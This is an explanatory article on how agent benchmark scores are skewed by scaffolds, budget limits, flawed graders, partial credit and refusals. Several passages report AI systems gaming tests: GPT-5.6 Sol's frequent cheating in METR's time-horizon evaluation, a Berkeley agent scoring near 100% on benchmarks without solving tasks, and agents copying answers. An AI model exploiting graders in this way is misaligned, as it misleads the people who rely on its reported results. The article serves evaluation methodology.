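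The choice therefore depends on the purpose of the test. A common scaffold makes sense for ranking models, provided the gaps between them are large compared with the effect of changing the scaffold. Astra's lead over Sol on ARC-AGI-3 is large enough, but the 4.9-point spread among leading models on SWE-bench Pro is not. For judging what harm people could do with a model, it makes sense to use its best available scaffold, because an attacker has no reason to use a worse one.

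Lee and Brumley suggest reading the plain scaffold's result as a floor and the result from the developer's own scaffold as a practical ceiling for attackers who use publicly available models. The floor is sound, but the ceiling is too low because Codex is only one scaffold, the test stopped it after 300 turns, and Kang and colleagues showed how much further other models got when their software restarted them. ARC Prize now plans to publish clearly labeled results from both of its harnesses. Readers could then compare models on equal terms and see how much each one gains from its provider's settings, as long as the older models get a second run too.

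## Grading rules that count working solutions as failures

An agent with enough turns, suitable tools and a reliable machine can finish its task and still score zero because of the grading. The tests may require something the task description didn't include, or the rules may exclude a working solution. A benchmark may also give no credit for unfinished work, or count a refusal as a wrong answer.

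### Tests that reject correct repairs

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real repairs to open-source Python projects. The agent gets a user's description of a problem and the code from before the repair. Hidden tests check whether the agent's version solves the problem without breaking anything else. The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own repair, so a different but equally correct repair can fail them.

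In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks to remove unfair ones, and it released 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of those tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the original repair that a correct solution doesn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description.

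One task asks the agent to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The original developers' fix included a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but the task description never mentions that name. If an agent puts the same logic in a function with a different name, the import fails and the tests never run its code.

If nobody can pass a share b of the tasks, no score can exceed 1 − b. The audit found flaws in 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500, which would put the ceiling at 83.6%. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so scores had little room left to rise.

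A ceiling also hides differences between strong models. With a ceiling of 70%, two models that score 60% and 65% look about equally good. But the first fails 14% of the tasks it could have passed, twice the second model's 7%.

The ceiling isn't a strict limit, however, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter name that wasn't in the task description, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the name from the project's release notes. A flawed test can therefore favour models that saw the answer in training over equally able models that didn't.

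Suppose a model scores 80%, and 31 of its 400 passes are on such tasks. Then 51 of its 100 failures are on flawed tasks and 49 are on apparently sound ones. Correcting the tests would raise its score, but about half of its failures would remain.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Among the same suspicious cases, AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while software engineers found 249.

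With 30% of the tasks broken, the highest possible score should be about 70%, yet the best model passed 80.3%, or 587 tasks. At least 56 of those passes came on broken tasks if 200 tasks are broken, and at least 105 did if 249 are. Part of the explanation is that "broken" includes tasks whose tests check too little and let incomplete repairs through. The engineers chose this as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, or about 69. Even if the model passed all of those, the count of 249 leaves at least 36 passes on tasks that the engineers considered too strict, too vague or misleading. Either the model guessed or remembered what the tests required, or the engineers were too harsh.

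These numbers are large compared with the gaps between models. The 4.9-point spread among six leading models on SWE-bench Pro equals about 36 tasks.

Graders can also go out of date. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a web task whose grader looked for a page element that the website had since removed. The agent did everything correctly, but the grader marked it wrong.

### Code execution through an unintended bug

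Some working solutions fail because of faulty tests, but benchmark designers exclude others on purpose. In ExploitGym, an agent that retrieves the secret value has broken in, but the benchmark counts this as a success only if an AI judge reads the transcript and finds that the agent used the bug it was given.

The table shows how many of the 898 tasks each model passed in two hours with and without the second condition.

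| Model | Retrieved the secret | Used the intended bug | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

Wang and colleagues defend the rule on two grounds. First, real programs often contain several flaws, some much easier to exploit than the intended one, and an agent may already know of flaws in older versions. Second, holding every agent to the same bug makes their results comparable and helps defenders judge how serious that bug is, which a company needs to know when deciding how urgently to fix it.

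The objection is that the agents did break in, and attackers have no reason to care which bug gives them access. Wang and colleagues noticed two patterns. In the more common one, the agent came across a more useful flaw near the intended one and switched to it. In the other, the agent decided that the given bug was unusable and looked for a new one, which is arguably a more worrying ability than the one the benchmark set out to measure. Wang and colleagues call these results an important sign of capability.

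The figure of 226 is the better starting point for estimating how much harm a model could do, but it may be somewhat too high. Some of the excluded runs may have relied on publicly known flaws, which would be useless against up-to-date software. Wang and colleagues don't report how many did. Counting the runs in which the agent found a flaw itself would settle much of the disagreement.

The rule also changes how much progress models appear to make. Mythos Preview broke in 6.3 times as often as Opus 4.6, but it used the intended bug 10.5 times as often. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 falls from 3.2 times to 2.2 times under the strict rule. Testers therefore can't assume that a strict rule either understates or exaggerates progress.

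Errors by the judge probably matter much less than the rule itself. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, was the only judge for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so Opus 4.6 graded its own runs. In the comparison with human experts, the judge made two errors, both among the 28 exploits that had used an unrelated bug. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes and one or two of Opus 4.6's 15 would be errors. Removing them would change the ratio of the two models' successes from 10.5 to about 11.

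### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scores

ExploitGym gives an agent no credit for getting most of the way to code execution, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 in the plain scaffold reached the engine-control tier on 13 bugs and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached it on none, but both would score zero if only code execution counted. Cheng and colleagues point out that every model could reach or trigger the bugs, but among Claude models only those since Opus 4.6 got any further. A pass-or-fail score would not have shown that progress until Mythos Preview arrived.

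*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, reports both kinds of score. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and emails, including an email that arrives partway through and changes the task. The benchmark divides each task into an average of 27 checkpoints and grades the final state of the computer against them, so an agent can do the work in any order.

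If sᵢ is the score on task i, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of tasks, the two measures are

partial score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

binary score = (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N.

With at most 500 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% under binary grading and 54.8% under partial grading on the same runs. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports both scores for two other computer-use models. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the average credit on tasks the model did not complete.

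| Model | Binary score | Partial score | Average on incomplete tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | 41% |
| Qwen-CUA | 18.5% | 48.4% | 37% |

Opus 4.8 scores higher than Qwen-CUA-Max on partial credit but lower on completed tasks. The 0.6-point difference in binary scores is less than one task, so neither measure reliably ranks the two.

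Binary scores are sensitive to small errors on long tasks. If an agent had a 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints independently, it would complete only 25% of tasks, compared with 58% if the chance were 98%. Real results are less extreme because failures cluster in some tasks, but a modest gain in reliability can still look like a sudden jump in ability.

Confusing partial and binary scores produces much larger errors. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra lists a partial score of 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while *OSWorld 2.0* gives a binary score of about 13% for GPT-5.5. Comparing these figures directly would suggest that OpenAI's models had improved fivefold, but most of the difference could come from the change of measure.

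Even partial scores from different sources may not be comparable. OpenAI used a later release of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access, which *RSIAgent* (2026) counts as 82 of the 108. *RSIAgent* also gives one task a zero because the task's set-up failed, which could lower a score by up to 1.2 points. OpenAI notes that it used the official settings for Claude, whereas Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading.

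Binary scoring is sometimes fairer than partial credit. An agent that collects every receipt but never submits the expense claim is of little use to someone who needs it filed, so a binary score is closer to what that user cares about. Partial credit is valuable in safety testing because it can show that a model is approaching a dangerous ability while its success rate is still zero.

### Refusals counted as wrong answers

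A model that declines to attempt a task gets no credit on either measure, whatever it could have done. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and answers a share a of the others correctly, its score is

(1 − r)a.

A model that refused to answer 60% of the questions on a test and got 60% of the rest right would score 24%. A reader who treated that score as a measure of knowledge would badly underestimate the model.

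On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 had 120 successes with OpenAI's safety filters switched off for approved research. When Wang and colleagues switched the filters back on and used the default prompt, the filters blocked 88.2% of runs before the agent had used a single tool. In the other runs, the agent got no further than looking around, so the model's score fell to zero.

A score of zero accurately reflects what an ordinary customer could do with GPT-5.5 and that prompt, but it understates what the model could do for someone who gets around the filters or has access without them.

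Switching off the filters doesn't remove refusals that a model learned in training. GPT-5.4 refused 36 ExploitGym tasks, but solving them at the same rate as the rest would have added only about two successes, so refusals barely affected its score.

In its launch table for Astra, OpenAI handles refusals by Claude models in three ways. On three science tests, it leaves out Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 because they refuse most of the questions. On ExploitGym, it gives results for Mythos, which it describes as Fable with fewer safeguards. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, it had Claude Opus 5 answer the questions that Anthropic's safeguards stopped Fable 5.1 from answering.

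Leaving a model out avoids a misleading score but gives readers no information about the model's scientific ability. Testing a version with fewer safeguards comes closest to measuring that ability. Including a substitute model's answers measures the service a customer might get from the two models together, and it can confuse comparisons. Fable 5.1 scored 58.1% on the medical test, below the older Fable 5's 60.9%, but OpenAI mentions the substitute, Opus 5, only for Fable 5.1, so part of the apparent decline may come from Opus 5's answers.

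Scoring only the questions a model answers isn't a complete solution either. Safeguards are likely to block the most advanced questions in fields such as biology, so the remaining ones may be easier than the test as a whole.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating raises a similar problem, because an agent that cheats hasn't shown whether it could have done the work honestly. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, had this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR measures it with more than 100 software tasks, which take people from a few minutes to about a day.

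METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
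| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would put Sol's time horizon at more than twenty times that of Opus 4.6. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of Sol's abilities.

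The estimates vary widely partly because few tasks are long enough to make them precise. Suppose a model's odds of success on a task of length t are h/t, where h is its time horizon. If the model passes half of the ten-hour tasks, its odds are 1 to 1 and its horizon is ten hours. If it passes 90%, its odds are 9 to 1 and its horizon is 90 hours. Reclassifying a few runs on the longest tasks can therefore multiply the estimated horizon, and any estimate far beyond a day is an extrapolation.

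As with runs that hit a limit, the two extreme treatments give lower and upper bounds. Counting every cheating run as a failure assumes that Sol could have done none of those tasks honestly, and counting them all as successes assumes that it could have done every one. Leaving the runs out avoids bias only if cheating is unrelated to how hard a task is. In Sol's case, it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

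The 11.3-hour figure isn't a guaranteed minimum, because any cheating that METR failed to detect counted as success. It could also be too low. METR believes the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so with clearer instructions, Sol might have honestly attempted some of the tasks, and METR would have learned whether it could do them.

METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on long-term trends and on other benchmark results that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

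METR has a stronger case for excluding these runs than ExploitGym has for excluding unintended bugs. An agent that uses an unintended bug has still broken into the system, but one that passes by exploiting the grader may not have produced usable software.

### Graders that accept too much

Graders that are too lenient make agents look stronger than they are, and this error can be just as large. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built to exploit weaknesses in the benchmarks. The agent scored 100% on five of them, about 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on the original OSWorld without solving a single task. This shows how badly such graders can fail, but it doesn't show how much they have raised ordinary agents' scores.

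*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability (2026)* looked for this problem in 2,385 records of agent runs on 15 benchmarks. In a sample of 53 runs on a science test, human reviewers found that the agent copied the answer from a source in 38 and worked it out in 12. The sample may not be typical. An automated detector caught 29 of the 38 copied answers, so a tester who relied on it alone would have missed about a quarter.

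The same benchmark can give credit for copied solutions and reject working ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The benchmark's strict tests were also rejecting correct repairs.

The two errors don't simply cancel out. Let p be the share of runs in which a model produces a correct solution, β the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects and α the share of incorrect ones that it accepts. The measured score is

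p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α.

If a grader rejects 20% of correct solutions (β) and accepts 5% of incorrect ones (α), a model that is right 90% of the time scores 72.5%, and one that is right 10% of the time scores 12.5%. The grader understates the strong model's success rate and slightly overstates the weak model's, so the gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 60.

This calculation assumes that the grader makes the same errors with every model. But models differ in how often they exploit a weak grader, as Sol's results at METR suggest. If the weak model got half of its incorrect solutions accepted, it would score 53% and rank above a model that didn't exploit the grader and was right half the time, which would score 42.5%.

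## How to find out whether a limit caused a low score

Five checks help to separate a limit's effect on a score from the effects of the scaffold, the grader and the model itself. The first three need only the records of the original runs, so it makes sense to start there:

1. Tabulate how the runs ended.
2. Read a sample of the transcripts that a limit cut off.
3. See whether the success rate was still rising at the limit.
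4. Rerun the cut-off tasks with a budget several times larger.
5. Change the other harness settings one at a time.

### What the saved runs can show

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified how 1,759 agent runs ended. The agents used a folder of older data, without internet access, to make forecasts such as which of four scientific papers would get the most citations. In 35.8% of runs the agent finished with the right answer, in 35.5% it finished with a wrong one, and in 28.7% it hit the message limit. Without the limit, the score could be anywhere from 35.8%, if every cut-off run had ended with a wrong answer, to 64.5%, if every one had ended with the right answer.

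Reading the cut-off transcripts narrows that range. Ye and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, sort them by cause:

| Why the run hit the limit | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent was going in circles | 283 | 56% |
| It ran out of messages without looping | 145 | 29% |
| Tool or environment errors | 22 | 4% |
| Other | 52 | 10% |

If the 145 runs that simply ran out were the only failed runs that could have succeeded, the highest possible score would be 44%, not 64.5%. The estimate is rough because some of those runs would have failed anyway, and an agent that is going in circles sometimes recovers.

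A tester should also check some of the labels by hand. Signs of progress are newly passing tests, new files or a more specific error message. A looping agent repeats the same commands and gets the same output. In the order task, both runs that reached the turn limit had found the fault and begun the edit, so they were making progress. Fifty transcripts are enough for a rough answer. If 30% show progress, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points.

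Completed runs are worth reading too. *Proof of Time* attributes 36% of the wrong answers mainly to trouble finding data or using tools. Extra messages might not fix those runs, but a better scaffold could.

The third check is the budget curve, which plots the success rate against the budget. In *OfficeTown*, Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026) drew such curves from saved runs on 406 office tasks, such as reconciling accounts in a spreadsheet. Each run counts as zero until the turn it ended on, and as its final score from then on. Kimi-K2.5 averaged 40 points out of 100 by turn 42 and 40.4 at the 48-turn limit, so its curve was almost flat at the end.

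A score that stays flat as the number of turns increases doesn't rule out other limits. The agents in OfficeTown also had only 900 seconds, so a model that averages more than 19 seconds per turn runs out of time before turn 48. A tester needs to tabulate each kind of limit separately.

If a score is still rising at the turn limit, the limit may have lowered it, but the curve doesn't show how much higher the score would go. In the earlier invented example, the newer model gains 3.8 points in the last 60 turns before the 300-turn limit and the older one gains 2.0. With more turns, the newer model could gain another 36 points, but the older one could gain only four.

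### Why re-scoring saved runs differs from rerunning them

A curve from saved runs may not match what an agent would score under a real limit of, say, 20 turns. An agent that knows its limit may skip checks, the software might ask for a final answer at the limit, or the grader might accept unfinished work. If an agent had a good enough spreadsheet by turn 20 but kept polishing it until turn 30, OfficeTown's curves give it no credit at turn 20.

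*When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (Shao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. Shao and colleagues asked agents questions about a user's old conversations and counted how often each agent searched a memory of those conversations before answering. In the original runs, a low step limit kept every agent to at most two searches. They then repeated every run that had exactly two searches, this time with a limit of six steps, and let the agent finish by itself. They replaced the old results of those runs with the new ones and left the other runs unchanged.

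The table shows the results for the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, over 10,000 runs, 4,485 of which were repeated.

| Outcome | Low step limit | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, at most two searches | 61.5% | 52.8% |
| Right answer, more than two searches | 0% | 10.4% |
| Wrong answer, at most two searches | 38.5% | 9.6% |
| Wrong answer, more than two searches | 0% | 27.2% |

Raising the limit increased the share of right answers by only 1.7 points, from 61.5% to 63.2%, but it greatly changed how the agent failed. The agent appeared to answer too soon under the low limit, but with the higher limit it mostly kept searching and still got the answer wrong. A tester who looked only at the low-limit runs might have blamed the limit for most of the failures, but the reruns show that it caused few of them.

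The same table shows that re-scoring longer runs can underestimate the score under a lower limit. Counting only the right answers that the six-step runs reached within two searches gives 52.8%, but agents actually limited to two searches scored 61.5%. The lower limit apparently made agents answer with what they had, which was often enough, while agents allowed six steps kept searching and so failed the two-search test. For the largest model, Qwen3-235B, the two methods agree to within 0.1 points, so testers can't apply the same correction to every model.

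This can affect which system looks better. With Qwen3-8B and the longest conversation histories, the memory system LiCoMemory led HippoRAG by 63.1% to 58.2% when any number of searches was allowed. When Shao and colleagues re-scored the same runs and accepted only answers given within two searches, LiCoMemory fell to 52.2% and HippoRAG led. But in the step-limit experiment, which covered all history lengths, re-scoring understated LiCoMemory's score by almost nine points, so LiCoMemory might have kept its lead under a real limit of two searches.

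Re-scoring is still useful for questions about runs that have already happened. Shao and colleagues point out that telling the agent a different budget each time would change its behaviour, so the comparison would no longer isolate the scoring rule. Rerunning is better for finding out what an agent would do under another limit.

OpenAI could test its explanation of GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% by re-scoring the runs behind the corrected 11.5% and counting the successes that came after turn 300. If about half did, the turn limit would explain the difference. If nearly all came earlier, some other change between the two tests must have raised the score. This would need no new runs, but it assumes that Sol did not pace itself by the limit.

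### Rerunning with a larger budget

The new limit should be several times the old one, because a small increase may still leave many runs cut off. A tester who cares about differences of five points can stop raising the limit once it cuts off fewer than 5% of runs.

Rerunning only the cut-off tasks saves money, but it gives those tasks a second chance. Suppose a limit cut off 20% of runs, and a fresh attempt at the same tasks under the same limit would succeed 30% of the time. Replacing the cut-off runs would then add six points even if the limit didn't change. Evaluators can correct for this by also rerunning those tasks under the old limit and comparing the two sets of reruns. If the software can restore a saved run, continuing it from where it stopped avoids the problem.

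The fifth check is for causes other than the budget. With Sol, the turn limit and the reasoning level may both have changed between the two tests. Separating their effects requires four sets of runs: the original settings, a higher turn limit only, a higher reasoning level only, and both together. The last set is needed because more reasoning may help only when the agent has enough turns to use it, as happened with Gemini 3.7 Flash in CLASHarness.

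Comparing whole scaffolds shows that the scaffold affects the score, but not which part of it is responsible. Wei and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in three scaffolds, and it fully completed 13.5% of tasks in their own, 8.6% in one called Pi and 4.9% in OpenCode. Each scaffold kept its own prompts and tools, so either could have caused the differences. Evaluation errors also counted as zero, and Pi had 18 of them while the researchers' own scaffold had four. Those errors probably don't explain the gap between the two, since Pi would still have been two tasks behind if all 18 had been passes.

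### The uncertainty of a six-point correction

OpenAI does not publish the runs behind Sol's 5.5% and 11.5%, so the uncertainty of the correction depends on an assumption about their number. With ten runs on each of the 20 bugs, each score would come from n = 200 runs. If all the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = √(0.055 × 0.945/200 + 0.115 × 0.885/200) = 0.028,

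or 2.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the six-point gain would then run from about 0.6 to 11.4 points. The looser settings probably helped, but they could have added almost nothing or tripled the score.

Runs on the same bug are not really independent, because some bugs are much easier than others. Wei and colleagues make the same point about repeated attempts at office tasks. If m is the number of runs per bug and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same bug, the usual correction multiplies the variance by

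1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large and the standard error rises to 4.6 points. The interval then runs from −3 to 15 points, which includes zero.

But both scores come from the same 20 bugs, so part of this extra uncertainty cancels. It is better to calculate the gain for each bug separately and see how much it varies. If all 12 extra successes came from two bugs, six on each, the standard error would be 4.1 points. The looser settings would clearly have helped on those two bugs, but the result would be weak evidence about other bugs.

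More runs reduce only part of the uncertainty. Assuming independence, reducing the standard error to one point would take about 1,540 runs per setting, or 77 per bug. Even then, the 20 bugs in the test would be a small sample of those Sol might face.

### How looser limits can overstate ability

Longer runs can also raise a score for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability, such as feedback from the grader. More turns allow more submissions, and if the agent learns whether each one was correct, it can guess until it is right. On a question with four options, even random guessing succeeds by the fourth submission. Evaluators can control for this by hiding the verdicts, unless a real user would have them too, or by allowing the same number of submissions under both limits.

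Keeping the best of many attempts has a similar effect. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each model three attempts at 161 practical tasks, such as scheduling meetings and gathering data from several services. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 84.3% of the tasks at least once but only 62.9% all three times. A tester who compares one attempt under the old limit with the best of three under the new one will find a gain even if the limit made no difference. The tester should use the same number of attempts under both limits and report the average per run alongside any best-of score.

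Messages that keep an agent working may contain hints. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) used teams of agents on 40 web security exercises. When an agent gave up or ran out of money, another took over with a summary of its work, and after three failures a critic model began to give advice. On one exercise, five agents failed and the sixth succeeded with an approach the critic had suggested. Because the agents and the critic produced that success together, it is reasonable to credit the model if the critic is the same model and hasn't seen the solution, but not if the advice comes from a stronger model or a person who knows the answer. With simple nudges, testers can control for hints by fixing the wording before the test, leaving out anything about the task and sending the same messages under both limits.

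Longer runs also give an agent more time to find a leaked answer or a fault in the grader. A tester should therefore inspect every success that came after the old limit and report any cheating separately, since METR's estimates for Sol varied widely depending on how METR treated cheating.

The inspection needs records that the agent can't edit. In *Claw-Eval*, a language model that judged from the conversation alone missed 44% of the safety violations that a fuller check found with server logs and saved files. Human reviewers agreed with the fuller check in all 12 missed cases. Cheating is different from a safety violation, but both can be invisible in the conversation.

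### When a larger budget does not help

Rani and colleagues found no steady relation between budget and success in CTFExplorer. They tested two models with three combinations of money per agent and number of agents:

| Budget per agent | Most agents per target | GPT-5.2: solved, average cost | Claude Opus 4.5: solved, average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.15 | 10 | 25 of 40, $1.90 | 10 of 40, $4.58 |
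| $0.30 | 7 | 22 of 40, $1.40 | 10 of 40, $4.52 |
| $1.00 | 4 | 24 of 40, $1.70 | 15 of 40, $5.51 |

This is weak evidence that money doesn't help. The budget per agent went up as the number of agents went down, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Agents could also ask for more money, which is why Opus 4.5 spent an average of $4.58 per target when ten agents at $0.15 each would have cost $1.50. Compared by actual spending, the results suggest that money does help, since neither model solved fewer targets when it spent more. But GPT-5.2's results differ by only three targets, which could easily be chance.

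The meaning of "solved" in the budget experiment is also unclear. In the main results, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 each found the correct hidden string on only seven of the 40 targets, so the experiment may have used a looser standard.

*Claw-Eval* gives clearer evidence that the benefit depends on the model. It varied reasoning effort rather than the turn limit, and counted a task as passed only if the model succeeded on all three attempts.

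| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.4 | Tool calls per run | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.8% | 12.5 | 32.3% | 5.9 |
| Medium | 61.5% | 15.1 | 34.2% | 6.2 |
| High | 60.2% | 18.1 | 55.9% | 11.6 |

A score that stays flat over part of a budget curve may still rise with a larger budget. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 23.6 points from low to high effort, while GPT-5.4's scores stayed within 3.7 points of each other. GPT-5.4 led at every level, but its lead shrank from 25.5 points to 4.3. Nearly all of Gemini's gain came between medium and high effort, where its tool calls also almost doubled. A tester who stopped at medium effort would have concluded that extra effort hardly helped either model.

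The strict scoring rule, which requires passing all three attempts, probably enlarges Gemini's gain. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, a score of 32.3% would correspond to passing 69% of single attempts, and 55.9% to passing 82%. The gain per attempt would then be about 14 points, compared with 23.6 under the strict rule.

Extra effort may even lower a score. In OfficeTown, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 16.5% of tasks at low effort and 13.5% at high effort, even though evaluation errors turned 34 low-effort results into zeros and only four high-effort ones. Each setting had one scored attempt per task, so the three-point difference could be chance, but the results don't suggest that the model needed more effort.

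### What to report with a score

Readers can do some of these checks themselves if a tester publishes the right details. For the order task, with its ten runs, the report could contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Limits and their units | 40 turns (one turn is one model response), 30 minutes, 2 million tokens of input and output |
| Cut-off rate | Turn limit 20%, full context 10%, other limits 0% |
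| Scaffold | Name and version, tools, wording of nudges, rule for summarising the context |
| Attempts | Ten runs, average score, with the crashed run left out |
| Feedback | No test results until the run ends |
| Refusals | One, counted as zero |
| Budget curve | Share of runs that had succeeded by turns 10, 20, 30 and 40 |

Shao and colleagues propose a similar list for tests of agent memory. They also report the 90th percentile of searches per run, meaning that nine runs in ten used that many or fewer. The same figure for turns would show how close the longer runs came to the limit.

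## Comparing model generations under a fixed budget

AISI found that newer models tend to gain more from larger budgets than older ones. A fixed limit therefore tends to lower newer models' scores more, so the size of the budget affects how fast AI appears to improve from one generation to the next.

### Gains from larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared three generations of models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). All six models used the same plain scaffold on 398 tasks from five benchmarks. Each model had ten runs per task, five with feedback on its answers and five without, for a total of almost 24,000 runs. The software replaced earlier turns with a summary whenever the context reached 130,000 tokens. The study also included existing AISI results on two cyber tests, which brought it to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

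Runs on the five main benchmarks could use between 5 million and 30 million tokens. The table shows how much higher the average score was than at a typical published budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
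| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column is calculated from the others and assumes that each tenfold increase in budget adds the same number of points. On that assumption, Terminal-Bench scores rose little mainly because the budget grew by only 37%. On HealthBench, all six models' scores had already levelled off within the typical budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

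The typical budget for Terminal-Bench, 7.3 million tokens, is also rather high. It is an estimate of what models use in 3.3 hours, the benchmark's longest time limit, but the median limit is 15 minutes. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Most of the improvement therefore comes at budgets lower than those in the table, and many testers use these lower budgets.

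Feedback made a large difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. It made little difference on FrontierMath, where the gains were 11.9 and 11.4 points. Even the gains without feedback are somewhat inflated, because McFadyen and colleagues credited each run with its best answer, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks.

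### Which models gain most

An earlier study, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, compared models released before November 2025 with models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and its partner Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both groups improved with larger budgets, but the newer models improved more. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely.

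McFadyen and colleagues tested whether newer models gain more on six benchmarks by measuring how steeply each model's score rose once it had begun to solve tasks. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, the rank correlation between this slope and the model's release date was 0.94 across ten models. It was 0.60 on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but with only six models, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 14% of the time. On the other three benchmarks, it was between −0.07 and 0.20. The pattern is therefore well supported for cyber tasks, plausible for FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, and unsupported for the rest.

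Newer models could also solve more tasks. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs. They estimated by regression that the share of tasks within reach was 49 percentage points higher for the newest model than for the oldest on the capture-the-flag tasks, 25 points higher on Terminal-Bench, but only four points higher on SWE-bench Pro.

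Second, newer models often needed fewer tokens for tasks that older models could already solve. On the 27 capture-the-flag tasks that every model could solve, the newest model used about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest. On the corresponding Terminal-Bench tasks, the figure was about 61%. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

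### Why long tasks run out of tokens first

AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any tested model used to solve it. The data cover 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. The relation is roughly a power law,

N = k·tᵃ,

where N is the number of tokens, t is the human time, k is a constant, and the exponent a is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If a = 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If a = 0.7, it needs 1.6 times as many.

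A budget of B tokens is then enough for tasks that take a person up to

t = (B/k)^(1/a).

Suppose an hour-long task needs 2 million tokens and a = 1. A budget of 2.5 million tokens covers tasks of up to 75 minutes, and a budget of 50 million covers tasks of up to 25 hours. Under the smaller budget, a model fails every two-hour task, however capable it is, but its results on ten-minute tasks are the same as under the larger one.

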